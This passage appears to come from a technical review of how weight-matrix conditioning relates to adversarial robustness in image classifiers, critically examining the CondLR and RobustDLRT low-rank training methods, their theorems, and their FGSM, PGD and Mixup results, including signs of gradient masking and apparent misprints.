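Singh and colleagues' results include a direct comparison, apparently unintended, between random noise and FGSM perturbations of the same size. One of their attacks first moves every pixel up or down at random by an amount α, then takes an FGSM step of size ε − α, where ε is the attack's total budget. They give α as 0.5, as do Sinha and Singh in the published version, but this exceeds every budget in the experiment and would make the FGSM step negative. The results fit α = 0.05 much better. If that was the value, the attack with a budget of 0.05 had no FGSM step and was pure noise. Under this attack, the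 ordinary convolutional network classified 99.11% of MNIST images and 89.60% of Fashion-MNIST images correctly, almost the same as without noise. FGSM perturbations of the same size reduced its accuracy to 94.86% and 50.13%, respectively.

The r(S) results could be mild evidence about attacks if the boundary stays nearly flat, because the √d rule then suggests that a network with better noise resistance should also have somewhat larger adversarial distances. This inference is risky. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) shows, for several standard datasets and models, that a network can withstand large random perturbations and still fail under small adversarial ones. We also cannot assume that the success of weight decay extends to attacks. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes that weight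 decay and other standard regularization do not generally make a network adversarially robust. It analyzes a network's linear part separately from its activations, and shows that the activations can make the network unstable even when the linear part is well-conditioned.

### Conditioning and trainability

Penalties on κ have a clearer effect on whether a network trains at all. Nenov and colleagues also used r(S) in a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses a noisy image and reconstructs it without the noise. The penalty lowered κ in all four layers, from 604 to 23 in the first, and the reconstructed digits look far better. But the unpenalized autoencoder also failed on images with almost no noise, so the penalty seems to have improved the training itself and not just the resistance to noise. The learning rate was 0.05, 500 times that of the classifier, and a lower one might also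 have helped.

Baek (2025), in *Chebyshev Moment Regularization (CMR)*, reports a similar recovery with a penalty on a smoothed logarithm of κ. Adding a small constant to the smallest squared singular value keeps this penalty finite when that value reaches zero. Baek trained a 15-layer network on MNIST from deliberately bad initial weights. After five passes over the data, ordinary training gave an average κ of about 3,900 and accuracy of about 10%, while training with the penalty gave 3.4 and about 86%. The initial weights were orthogonal matrices multiplied by 0.06, which have κ = 1, although Baek describes them as ill-conditioned. Training was difficult because of their small scale, since fifteen such layers shrink a signal by a factor of about 10¹⁸ and hardly anything reaches the output. Baek did not test adversarial attacks, and 86% is low for MNIST.

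An exact theorem relates κ to the speed of training, but here κ is the condition number of a different matrix, the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the loss. If the loss is strongly convex, each step of gradient descent with a suitable step size multiplies the squared distance to the best weights by at most 1 − 1/κ, which is 0.9 for κ = 10 and 0.999 for κ = 1,000. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make published models hard to misuse. It applies r to the Hessian of the model's intended task, which keeps the model easy to train for that task. For a harmful task, it uses a counterpart of r that raises the Hessian's κ, so that fine-tuning the model for that task is slow.

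## CondLR: low-rank training with bounded singular values

CondLR sets a limit on each layer's κ in advance and enforces it after every update. With a penalty, the final κ instead depends on how strongly the classification loss counteracts the penalty. Savostianova and colleagues designed CondLR for compressed networks because they found that ordinary low-rank training makes κ grow sharply and makes networks easier to attack.

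### How compression worsens conditioning

A low-rank layer replaces an n × m weight matrix W with the product USVᵀ, where U and V are thin matrices with r columns each and S is an r × r core. The layer stores r(n + m + r) numbers instead of nm. For a 512 × 512 matrix, rank 115 removes half of the parameters and rank 48 removes 80%. At these ranks, the layer maps 397 and 464 of its 512 input dimensions to zero, respectively, regardless of its κ. If the columns of U and of V are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), the non-zero singular values of W are those of S, so a method can control κ by changing only S.

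Savostianova and colleagues tracked κ in the four layers of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, as it learned MNIST. In the full-size network, κ grew moderately and stayed on the order of ten. With 80% of the parameters removed, it reached roughly 1,000 with a plain factorization W = UVᵀ, and roughly 10 million with two more elaborate methods, dynamical low-rank training (DLRT) and SVD prune. DLRT trains the three factors using much the same equations as CondLR but does not limit κ. SVD prune adds a penalty that favours low rank.

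Their explanation is that the singular values of a small layer have to grow very large to make up for the missing parameters. This can only be a partial explanation, since κ rises only if some singular values grow more than others. The size of the effect also varies. Schotthöfer and colleagues saw κ pass 1,000 after a few iterations in one layer of a low-rank VGG16, but compression less than doubled κ in the VGG16 layer discussed earlier, and they warn that the gap may be even smaller elsewhere.

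Langenberg, Balda and colleagues had earlier reported, in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), that adversarial training tends to produce low-rank, sparse weight matrices, and that penalties favouring such matrices make a network significantly more robust. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), could not confirm either claim on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the network towards low rank changed its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 from 31.98% to 31.53%. With adversarial training and a budget of 8/255, low rank lowered this accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

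More recent evidence supports the finding by Savostianova and colleagues that low-rank training can reduce robustness, but suggests a different reason. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on MNIST and penalized the sum of the singular values, which drives most of them towards zero. After every step they rescaled the matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of the squared singular values), so that the network could not reduce the penalty just by shrinking its weights. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy under attack fell steeply and the adversarial perturbations lined up more closely with the directions of the largest singular values. They found the same decline in accuracy in larger networks on CIFAR-10, using AutoPGD, one of the self-adjusting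 attacks in AutoAttack.

Their theory concerns the Lipschitz constant, but κ appears in it. For an n × n matrix of rank r, one of their bounds reduces to

‖W‖₂ ≤ κ · (√n / r) · ‖W‖F

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm and ‖W‖F the Frobenius norm. The reasoning is short. Each of the r non-zero singular values is at least σmax/κ, so their sum is at least rσmax/κ, and the sum of n non-negative numbers is never more than √n times the root of the sum of their squares.

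On this account, a high κ is harmful because it allows a matrix with a given Frobenius norm to have a larger spectral norm. Low rank also allows this, even when κ is 1. A 512 × 512 matrix whose singular values all equal 1 has κ = 1 and a spectral norm of 1. A rank-48 matrix with the same Frobenius norm and equal non-zero singular values also has κ = 1, but its spectral norm is √(512/48), or about 3.3. Limiting κ would therefore undo only part of the damage from compression.

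### One training step

CondLR needs two settings: a rank r for each layer and a tolerance τ, which limits κ to 1 + τ. At each training step, and for each layer, it does the following:

1. Take an optimizer step on U, then restore its orthonormal columns.
2. Do the same for V.
3. Take an optimizer step on S.
4. Compute s, the root mean square of the singular values of S, and h = τs/(2 + τ).
5. Move every singular value of S that lies outside the band from s − h to s + h to the nearer edge.

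The updates of U, V and S can run in parallel. To make the columns orthonormal again, Savostianova and colleagues use a QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into one with orthonormal columns and a triangular one, and keep the first factor. The formula for h makes the ratio of the band's edges, (s + h)/(s − h), equal to 1 + τ.

For singular values of 3, 2 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the mean of the squares is 14/3, so s is 2.16, h is 0.103, and the band runs from 2.06 to 2.26. Clipping lowers the 3 to 2.26 and raises the 2 and the 1 to 2.06, which reduces κ from 3 to 1.1 in one step. A single Parseval update with the strength that Cisse and colleagues used would change each value by less than 0.01.

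The centre of the band moves with the weights. If training makes all the singular values of a layer ten times larger, s and h also grow tenfold, so clipping does not undo the growth. CondLR therefore limits κ but not the spectral norm. The orthogonal layers discussed earlier hold both constant, as does a variant that Savostianova and colleagues also tested, which keeps all the singular values of S at exactly 1.

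The gradient that CondLR uses for U shows a second reason to keep S well-conditioned, one that has nothing to do with attackers:

G = (I − UUᵀ) · ∇U L · (SSᵀ)⁻¹

∇U L is the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to U. The first factor removes the part of the update that would only recombine the existing columns of U, since changes to S can already do that. The last factor is an inverse, which can make the update very large when S has a small singular value σ. In that direction, the ordinary gradient shrinks in proportion to σ and the inverse multiplies it by 1/σ², so the net factor is 1/σ. At σ = 0.01, the update is a hundred times larger than at σ = 1. Clipping prevents this by keeping every singular value near s. With τ = 0, the inverse is division by s².

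To test this, Savostianova and colleagues started LeNet5 from weights whose singular values halved from one to the next. This start made the plain factorization and SVD prune train very badly, but it did not hurt CondLR or DLRT. Since DLRT places no limit on κ, handling a bad start does not require clipping.

CondLR's main practical weakness is that the user has to fix the rank of each layer before training. Schotthöfer and colleagues object that with a badly chosen rank, the clipping acts as a strong regularizer and can reduce accuracy. A rank that is too high is also more likely to go unnoticed, because the singular values of superfluous directions cannot shrink towards zero.

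### The approximation theorem and the cost

Savostianova and colleagues prove a bound on how far CondLR's weights can be from those of full-size training. Let W(t) be the weights that a full-size layer would have at time t if gradient descent took infinitely small steps. The theorem assumes that W(t) always equals a rank-r matrix whose non-zero singular values all lie inside the band, plus a remainder that changes at a rate of at most η. It also assumes that CondLR starts from this rank-r matrix at t = 0, that the gradient's norm is at most some number μ, and that the learning rate λ is at most (s − h)/(4√(2μη)). After k steps, the distance between CondLR's weights and W(kλ) is at most 3λη.

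The bound is useful because it has no term that becomes very large when singular values are small, even though one might expect such a term from the inverse above. A small singular value only tightens the limit on the learning rate, and the band keeps the singular values away from zero.

The proof covers less than the theorem states. It bounds the error by 3λη over a time λ, which is one training step. Errors can add up, and the same argument over k steps would give 3kλη, provided that kλ also stays below the limit on λ. The proof also analyses the continuous equations behind the algorithm, which do not include clipping. It uses the band only by assuming that full-size training already stays close to a well-conditioned low-rank matrix. The full-size LeNet5 has κ values of about ten, which is not evidence that ordinary training does this with a tolerance of 0.1. The theorem compares two sets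 of weights, so it does not show whether either resists attacks.

Savostianova and colleagues count r(1 + r)(n + m) + r³ operations per layer at each step, compared with nm for a full-size layer. They conclude that for a square layer CondLR needs fewer operations if r is below √n. This condition is demanding, since for n = 512 it means a rank of at most 22, which removes 91% of the parameters, more than in any of their experiments. At rank 48 their count is almost ten times that of the full-size layer.

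However, the count leaves out the batch size, so it overstates how much computation CondLR needs relative to full-size training. The computation needed to pass images through a layer grows with the number of images, while CondLR decomposes U, V and S only once per step. For their batches of 128 images, a rough count gives CondLR 22% of the full-size computation at rank 48 and 65% at rank 115, assuming the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. They publish no training times to check either estimate. After training, the decompositions are no longer needed, and the saving in computation is close to the compression rate.

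### Small gains over the full-size network

The main experiments use LeNet5 on MNIST and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, both without data augmentation. In the code example in COMPiLELab's *CondLR*, LeNet5 uses leaky ReLU activations, and its last layer has a compression rate of zero. Two of the comparison methods, Cayley SGD and Projected SGD, train full-size networks whose weight matrices have orthonormal columns, so every layer has κ = 1. "Vanilla" is the plain factorization.

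The table gives the results for VGG16. The FGSM budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm, the PGD budgets in the ℓ2 norm, and the PGD attack takes ten steps.

| Method | Compression | Limit on κ | Clean | FGSM 0.002 | FGSM 0.006 | PGD 0.1 | PGD 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | none | 91.04% | 75.20% | 45.92% | 67.04% | 31.88% |
| Cayley SGD | 0% | 1 | 89.62% | 74.46% | 45.29% | 67.68% | 23.62% |
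| Projected SGD | 0% | 1 | 89.70% | 74.55% | 45.74% | 67.64% | 23.64% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 1 | 90.99% | 74.56% | 42.92% | 66.08% | 20.78% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 1.1 | 90.93% | 74.11% | 48.78% | 67.03% | 54.58% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 89.97% | 72.25% | 50.17% | 64.84% | 54.25% |
| CondLR, values fixed at 1 | 50% | 1 | 91.38% | 73.22% | 40.54% | 63.18% | 13.88% |
| Vanilla | 50% | none | 89.97% | 67.71% | 38.49% | 55.74% | 21.84% |
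| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 1 | 90.66% | 72.63% | 40.00% | 63.24% | 16.03% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 1.1 | 90.48% | 71.23% | 40.13% | 61.00% | 23.97% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 80% | 1.5 | 89.33% | 68.23% | 36.66% | 57.45% | 17.84% |
| Vanilla | 80% | none | 88.10% | 64.24% | 42.66% at 0.004, 29.90% at 0.006 | 51.40% | 10.37% |

With half the parameters and τ = 0.1, CondLR almost matches ordinary training on clean images and is 2.9 points more accurate under FGSM at a budget of 0.006. The lead is small but probably not chance, since the standard deviation between runs is below one point for both. CondLR falls to 48.78% accuracy at that budget, and the ordinary network falls to the same accuracy at about 0.0055, so the attacker needs a budget only 9% larger against CondLR. At budgets of 0.001 and 0.002, the ordinary network is about one point more accurate. At 80% compression, every version of CondLR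 is less accurate than the ordinary network under every attack in the table.

The largest attack budget is also small, at 0.006, or about 1.5/255, a fifth of the usual 8/255. Adversarial training has a far greater effect than CondLR at this scale. Goldblum and colleagues report that it raised their ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 31.98% to 74.27%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.66% to 79.37%. At almost the same budget, 0.004, CondLR with τ = 0.1 raised VGG16's accuracy under the weaker FGSM attack from 58.22% to 59.85%. Savostianova and colleagues did not combine the two methods because generating attacks during training would use much of the computation that low rank saves.

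The gain is clearer on MNIST. At a budget of 0.06, accuracy under attack was 94.07% with ordinary training and 96.77% with CondLR at τ = 0.1 and 50% compression, which cuts the errors by almost half. At 80% compression, CondLR was still slightly ahead at 94.44%. Clean accuracy was between 98% and 99% throughout. This test again used only FGSM, at a fifth of the largest budget that Singh and colleagues used on the same dataset.

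### Conditioning among networks of the same size

CondLR's results are strongest when compared with those of other compressed networks. At 80% compression, it beats the plain factorization by 10.2 points under FGSM at 0.006, 9.6 points under PGD at 0.1, and 2.4 points on clean images. Under FGSM, the plain factorization was 16 points less accurate than ordinary training, so CondLR recovers well over half of that loss. SVD prune does slightly worse than the plain factorization. DLRT does one point better than the plain factorization under FGSM at 0.006, but its clean accuracy is much lower, at 80.92%.

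At this compression rate, accuracy under PGD at 0.1 also falls as the limit on κ loosens, from 63.24% with a limit of 1 to 61.00% at 1.1, 57.45% at 1.5 and 51.40% with no limit. Dividing each figure by the network's clean accuracy leaves the order unchanged. Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to a dose-response relationship supporting the conditioning argument.

It does not separate κ from the spectral norm. Savostianova and colleagues report that the singular values of unconstrained low-rank layers become very large, and clipping cuts the largest ones first. Barsbey and colleagues' bound would predict the same order from the Lipschitz constant alone. The scale of the weights is unconstrained in all four networks, and Savostianova and colleagues report neither spectral norms nor margins.

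The variant with all singular values fixed at 1 differs from CondLR with τ = 0 only in the scale of the weights, so comparing them partly separates the effect of scale from that of conditioning. At 80% compression, the fixed-scale variant has 61.53% accuracy under PGD at 0.1, 1.7 points less than the version with free scale but 10 points more than the plain factorization. Keeping the scale small therefore gives no extra robustness here once the conditioning is perfect. But a smaller scale also changes how the cross-entropy loss treats margins, as it did for the orthogonal networks of Béthune and colleagues, so this comparison does not isolate one cause.

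### Perfect conditioning without more robustness

On CIFAR-10, full-size networks with κ = 1 in every layer are not clearly more robust than ordinary ones, which is evidence against κ governing robustness. Under FGSM at 0.006, accuracy is 45.29% with Cayley SGD and 45.74% with Projected SGD, the two methods that keep κ = 1, against 45.92% with ordinary training. Both methods also lose about 1.4 points of clean accuracy. Under PGD at 0.1, they are ahead by about 0.6 points, roughly the standard deviation between runs. On MNIST, they gain 0.8 and 0.7 points at 0.06.

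CondLR shows the same pattern. At 50% compression, the two versions with κ = 1 score 42.92% and 40.54% under FGSM at 0.006, both below ordinary training. The versions with looser limits beat ordinary training, and the loosest does best, so CondLR's accuracy at this perturbation size rises as the product bound gets worse. At 0.002 the order is reversed, but the differences are small and all three versions of CondLR score below ordinary training.

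Compression complicates the comparison on MNIST as well. CondLR with τ = 0 and half the parameters reaches 95.80% at 0.06, about one point more than the full-size networks with orthonormal columns. All of these networks have κ = 1, so κ cannot explain the difference. The lower rank or the different optimizer might explain it.

An independent experiment by Goldblum and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with the argument. They fine-tuned a trained full-size ResNet-18 while clipping singular values to raise each layer's effective rank, defined as the sum of the singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For a given number of singular values, effective rank is highest when they are all equal. In the example above, CondLR's clipping raises it from 1.60 to 1.73, which to two decimal places is the maximum for three values (√3). In their experiment, clipping lowered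 the network's accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 31.98% to 22.01%, and its clean accuracy by one point. In a version of the network without skip connections, accuracy under PGD fell from 31.34% to 18.81%.

Goldblum and colleagues do not report κ, and effective rank can rise while the smallest singular value stays tiny. Fine-tuning after clipping also differs from training under a constraint from the start. But if uneven singular values are a main cause of fragility, pushing them closer together should not have reduced robust accuracy by a third. With adversarial training, the same clipping made almost no difference, raising accuracy at 8/255 from 35.38% to 35.55% in one network and from 35.95% to 36.45% in the other.

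### PGD results and possible gradient masking

CondLR with τ = 0.1 and half the parameters has the most striking results under PGD. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy is 54.58%, compared with 31.88% for ordinary training. This would be a very large gain for a method without adversarial training if it reflected true robustness.

The course of the curve makes it doubtful. The table below follows the networks as the ℓ2 budget grows.

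| Network | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.04% | 50.21% | 42.22% | 34.70% | 31.88% |
| Cayley SGD | 67.68% | 51.09% | 40.87% | 29.21% | 23.62% |
| CondLR, τ = 0, 50% | 66.08% | 47.12% | 36.65% | 25.51% | 20.78% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1, 50% | 67.03% | 59.15% | 56.92% | 55.28% | 54.58% |

When the perturbation budget rises from 0.16 to 0.3, CondLR with τ = 0.1 loses less than five points of accuracy, while Cayley SGD loses 27. A large enough perturbation can always change the class, so CondLR's levelling off near 55% suggests that the attack has stopped working on about half of the images. The results also vary widely between runs at 0.3, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, compared with 0.2 on clean images. CondLR with τ = 0.5 also levels off near 55%.

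Very large scores could produce this pattern, because they make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero. CondLR does not limit the scale of the weights when τ is above zero, and the variant with singular values fixed at 1 shows no plateau. But the version with τ = 0 shows no plateau either, even though its scale is also unlimited, so scale may not be the whole explanation. An easy test would be to divide the scores by a constant before the attack, as Croce and Hein did. Savostianova and colleagues did not report such a test or run AutoAttack.

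The same doubt applies to ordinary training, whose curve nearly matches that of Cayley SGD up to 0.16 and then flattens. If masking protects some of the ordinary network's images at larger budgets, the apparent deficit of the κ = 1 networks at 0.3 is as unreliable as CondLR's apparent lead. The results at 0.1 are easier to trust, and there the ordinary network, the two orthogonal networks and CondLR with τ = 0.1 are within 0.7 points of one another.

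A further test on WideResNet-16-4, a residual network, adds little. At 50% compression and τ = 0.1, CondLR improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.29% to 92.71%. At the largest perturbation budget, 0.0016, it was slightly less accurate than ordinary training under both FGSM (72.23% against 72.63%) and PGD (73.74% against 74.35%). On CIFAR-100, its lead under FGSM shrank from 6.5 points at 0.0003 to 1.7 at 0.0016, as one would expect if most of the lead came from better clean accuracy.

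PGD did less damage than FGSM to every CIFAR-10 network at the smaller budgets, and to the ordinary network at every budget. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign, and it suggests that the PGD attack was poorly configured. The budgets are also too small to represent a practical threat. A budget of 0.0016 is a change of 0.4 on the scale of 0 to 255, so saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would round every colour value back to the original.

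## RobustDLRT: a conditioning penalty with adaptive rank

Like CondLR, RobustDLRT compresses and conditions a network at the same time, but the user does not have to fix each layer's rank in advance. It builds on dynamical low-rank training (DLRT), which adjusts the ranks during training. RobustDLRT adds a penalty to the loss that draws the singular values of each layer's core matrix S together, whereas CondLR clips singular values. Schotthöfer and colleagues presented their method in an oral session at NeurIPS in December 2025.

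### The penalty R(S)

For a core matrix S of rank r, the penalty is

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖F, with α² = ‖S‖F² / r

Here ‖·‖F is the Frobenius norm, so α² is the mean of the squared singular values. Written out in singular values, the penalty satisfies

R(S)² = (σ₁² − α²)² + … + (σᵣ² − α²)²

R(S) is zero only when all the singular values are equal. The orthogonality penalty of Singh and colleagues has almost the same form but pulls the singular values towards 1, whereas the target in R(S) changes with the weights. The r(S) penalty of Nenov and colleagues compares only the largest squared singular value with the mean, while R(S) includes the deviation of every squared value from the mean.

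For singular values 3, 2 and 1, the squares are 9, 4 and 1 and their mean is 4.67. The departures are 4.33, −0.67 and −3.67, so R is about 5.7. The gradient is

∇R(S) = 2S(SᵀS − α²I) / R(S)

A gradient step of size 0.1 changes the three values to 2.55, 2.05 and 1.13, and κ falls from 3 to 2.26. Because R is a norm, not a squared norm, its gradient does not shrink as the values converge. Schotthöfer and colleagues found that κ quickly approached 1 in one layer of a VGG16 network trained with the penalty, and did so faster when the penalty's weight β was larger.

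Like r(S), R(S) depends on scale, and a small gradient descent step on R(S) lowers the largest singular value unless all the singular values are already equal. The penalty therefore reduces the spectral norm along with κ, and a gain in robustness could come from either reduction.

Schotthöfer and colleagues prove that

κ(S) ≤ exp( R(S) / (√2 σᵣ²) )

where σᵣ is the smallest singular value. In the example this gives about 57, against a true κ of 3. The proof has two steps. The first shows that σ₁² − σᵣ² is at most √2 R, which is nearly exact here (8 against 8.08). The second shows that the logarithm of κ is at most (σ₁² − σᵣ²)/(2σᵣ²), and almost all the looseness enters there, since log 3 is 1.1 and the right-hand side is 4. The bound is tight only when κ is already close to 1. For singular values of 1.1, 1.05 and 1, it gives 1.11 against a true κ of 1.1. For the low-rank VGG16 layer whose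 κ was 3.38 without the penalty, it cannot give anything below 186. It therefore confirms that driving R to zero drives κ to 1, provided σᵣ does not vanish, but it is a poor gauge of κ before that point.

The paper also offers a theorem as proof that the penalty does not degrade training. The theorem covers a much simpler problem, fitting one matrix S to a fixed target M by least squares with the penalty added. It implies that S eventually lies within 2√(β(1 + 2β)) · ‖M‖F of the target. With β = 0.075, a typical value in the experiments, the permitted error is 59% of the size of M. With β = 0.2, the largest value used for any reported result, it is 106%, so a matrix of zeros would satisfy the guarantee. Only the experiments can show whether the penalty harms clean accuracy.

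### One training step

Each layer stores its weights as USVᵀ, where U and V have r orthonormal columns each. A training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradients of the loss with respect to U and V, append them as r extra columns to each, and make all 2r columns orthonormal.
2. Rewrite the current weights in the enlarged bases, which gives a 2r × 2r core.
3. Hold the bases fixed and train only the core, on the loss plus β R, for ten optimizer steps (75 on ImageNet).
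4. Compute the singular values of the core, discard the smallest ones, and rotate the bases to match.

The first part gives the layer new directions to use, and the last removes those that training did not need. It drops as many of the smallest singular values as it can while keeping the root of the sum of their squares below a fixed share of the core's Frobenius norm, which is 10% for VGG16. If the core ends with singular values 3, 2, 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the last three have a combined size of 0.374 and the threshold is 0.376, so all three are dropped and the rank returns to 3. If the fourth value had grown to 0.4, it would have stayed and the rank would have risen to 4.

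Enlarging the core makes R large even if the old core was perfectly conditioned, because half of the singular values are then zero. For example, a core with singular values 1 and 1 has R = 0, but after enlargement the values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and R = 1. The gradient of R cannot change a singular value that is zero, so at first the penalty only shrinks the existing ones. Once the classification loss has made the new values nonzero, the penalty enlarges them too. Schotthöfer and colleagues acknowledge that this could keep superfluous directions above the threshold and reduce compression. But the compression rates with and without the penalty differ by less than two percentage points in every comparison.

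### Why the bases must be orthonormal

Like CondLR, RobustDLRT controls κ through S alone, which works only if U and V have orthonormal columns. Otherwise, S can be perfectly conditioned when the layer is not. For example, if S and V are identity matrices and U is diag(10, 1), then R(S) = 0 but the layer has κ = 10. Orthonormality also makes R independent of U and V, so the first part of the training step can ignore the penalty.

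To show that orthonormal bases matter, Schotthöfer and colleagues applied the penalty to a version that trains all three factors by ordinary gradient descent, which they call LoRA after a popular fine-tuning method. On aerial photographs, at about 96% compression, this version reached 88.57% clean accuracy and 73.81% under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.1, while RobustDLRT reached 94.61% and 78.68%. The comparison supports using orthonormal bases to train accurate compressed networks. It is weaker evidence that they improve robustness, because both networks kept 83% of their clean accuracy under attack. DLRT without the penalty kept 77%, and by this measure the penalty helped the LoRA version as much as RobustDLRT.

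The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-way array, with one index for output channels, one for input channels and two for the position within the filter. Only the channel indices are long enough to be worth compressing, so the layer becomes a sequence of three operations. The first mixes the input channels down to a smaller number, the second applies a small convolution to those, and the third expands the result to the full number of output channels. The penalty acts on the filters of the middle convolution, arranged as a matrix with one row per reduced output channel. With 64 reduced channels on each side and 3 × 3 filters, this matrix is 64 × 576, and computing the penalty requires only the 64 × 64 product of the matrix with its transpose. As with the earlier methods, the matrix describes how the filters act on a single patch, so its κ can differ from that of the whole convolution.

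The penalty adds little computation because it works on such small matrices. One pass over ImageNet took 26 minutes 7 seconds without it and 27 minutes 51 seconds with it. That is a 6.6% increase, although Schotthöfer and colleagues put the overhead at roughly 3%.

### Accuracy under FGSM

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 and the UC Merced (UCM) dataset, which contains 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 land-use classes. Schotthöfer and colleagues test VGG16, the shallower VGG11 and a vision transformer (ViT) with 86 million parameters. Every network starts from weights trained on ImageNet, and the figures are means over ten training runs. The table shows results for VGG16 and ViT. "Full-size" means ordinary training without compression.

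| Data and network | Training | Compression | Clean | FGSM 0.3 | Jitter 0.045 | Mixup 0.1 | Mixup 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, VGG16 | Full-size | 0% | 94.40% | 54.96% | 85.05% | 37.25% | 23.05% |
| | DLRT | 95.30% | 93.92% | 43.39% | 67.41% | 40.42% | 20.13% |
| | RobustDLRT | 95.84% | 94.61% | 53.30% | 79.81% | 70.12% | 47.31% |
| UCM, ViT | Full-size | 0% | 96.72% | 89.71% | 93.21% | 51.05% | 43.91% |
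| | DLRT | 86.7% | 96.38% | 62.45% | 79.81% | 41.52% | 35.91% |
| | RobustDLRT | 87.9% | 96.41% | 69.94% | 84.19% | 46.39% | 40.76% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Full-size | 0% | 89.82% | 34.97% | 73.54% | 37.36% | 16.12% |
| | DLRT | 94.37% | 89.23% | 28.74% | 66.21% | 59.88% | 38.98% |
| | RobustDLRT | 94.18% | 89.49% | 32.77% | 69.93% | 84.80% | 81.26% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | Full-size | 0% | 95.42% | 32.09% | 77.20% | 16.03% | 13.29% |
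| | DLRT | 73.42% | 95.39% | 30.32% | 76.16% | 17.43% | 14.49% |
| | RobustDLRT | 75.21% | 94.66% | 38.05% | 83.03% | 27.80% | 18.34% |

For VGG16 on UCM, compression lowered accuracy under FGSM at 0.3 by 11.6 points, and the penalty recovered 9.9 of them. Clean accuracy changed by no more than the variation between runs. The share recovered varied widely between cases. It was 90% for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and 37% for the same network on UCM, where accuracy at 0.3 was 39.45% at full size, 28.92% with DLRT and 32.85% with RobustDLRT.

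The transformers fall at the two extremes. On UCM, the penalized transformer reached 69.9%, almost 20 points below the full-size one. On CIFAR-10, it beat the full-size network by 6 points and lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy, though it was also compressed less, by 75%. A larger transformer on ImageNet, compressed by 58%, showed a similar gain. Its accuracy at 0.3 was 25.24% with the penalty, 15.47% without it and 16.03% at full size. Compression lowered its clean accuracy from 74.37% to 72.27%, and adding the penalty did not lower it further.

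The tests use a variant of FGSM that Schotthöfer and colleagues call ℓ2-FGSM. The name is misleading, because the budget ε limits the largest change to a single value, as in an ℓ∞ attack. The attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies the result by ε, so all the other values change by less. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Euclidean length of the perturbation can be anywhere from ε to about 55 ε, depending on how evenly the gradient spreads over the image. A network whose gradient is concentrated on a few pixels therefore faces a much weaker attack at the same ε, so if the penalty changes the shape of the gradients, it also changes the strength of the test.

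Schotthöfer and colleagues report results for the best-performing β for each network and attack separately. This makes the method look better than it would in practice, where a defender has to choose one β without knowing which attack will come. For VGG16 on UCM, the best β is 0.075 for FGSM, 0.2 for Jitter and 0.15 for Mixup, so no single network achieved all the figures in that row.

### The penalty without compression

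In an appendix, Schotthöfer and colleagues tested the conditioning argument more directly by applying R to the full-size VGG16 on UCM, without the complication of low rank.

| β | Clean | FGSM 0.1 | FGSM 0.3 | FGSM 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.40% | 76.40% | 54.96% | 45.14% |
| 0.0001 | 91.69% | 78.43% | 53.31% | 42.99% |
| 0.001 | 88.81% | 76.34% | 53.77% | 44.38% |
| 0.01 | 88.22% | 72.72% | 48.89% | 38.61% |
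| 0.05 | 90.45% | 80.55% | 59.29% | 46.61% |
| 0.1 | 92.51% | 86.32% | 68.01% | 55.52% |
| 0.2 | 89.20% | 81.96% | 65.20% | 53.29% |

With β = 0.1, accuracy at a budget of 0.3 rose by 13 points. An attacker needs a budget about 70% larger to reduce this network's accuracy to that of the unpenalized one, compared with about 20% larger with Singh and colleagues' penalty in small networks. Clean accuracy is as high as without the penalty if the 92.40% in this table is correct. The main results give 94.40% for what appears to be the same network, with identical figures under attack, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

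Robustness does not rise steadily with β, however. At β = 0.01, the penalty lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. If κ governs robustness, a weak pull towards similar singular values should have helped a little. The paper does not report κ or spectral norms for these seven settings, which would have been the natural way to investigate the drop.

Compression still reduces robustness when both networks have the penalty. In the table, the full-size network with β = 0.1 reached 68.0% at 0.3, and the compressed one reached 53.3%. In the one VGG16 layer whose spectrum the paper plots, the penalized low-rank core is better conditioned than the ordinary full-size layer, whose κ is 1.97. Yet the compressed network was slightly less accurate under this attack than the ordinary one. One layer is weak evidence, but if κ were the main reason that compressed networks are fragile, lowering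 it that far should have closed the gap.

### The Mixup result

The paper's most striking result is for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under the Mixup attack. At a budget of 0.75, RobustDLRT reached 81.3% accuracy, 8 points below its clean accuracy, while the full-size network reached 16.1%.

This cannot be the network's true robust accuracy, which is at most 32.77% at ε = 0.75. In the same table, the FGSM variant at ε = 0.3 reduces RobustDLRT's accuracy to 32.77% with the same β of 0.05. Both FGSM and Mixup limit the change to each value by ε, so every perturbation allowed at 0.3 is also allowed at 0.75. The Mixup attack takes five steps with a much larger budget but does far less damage than a single step of FGSM, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

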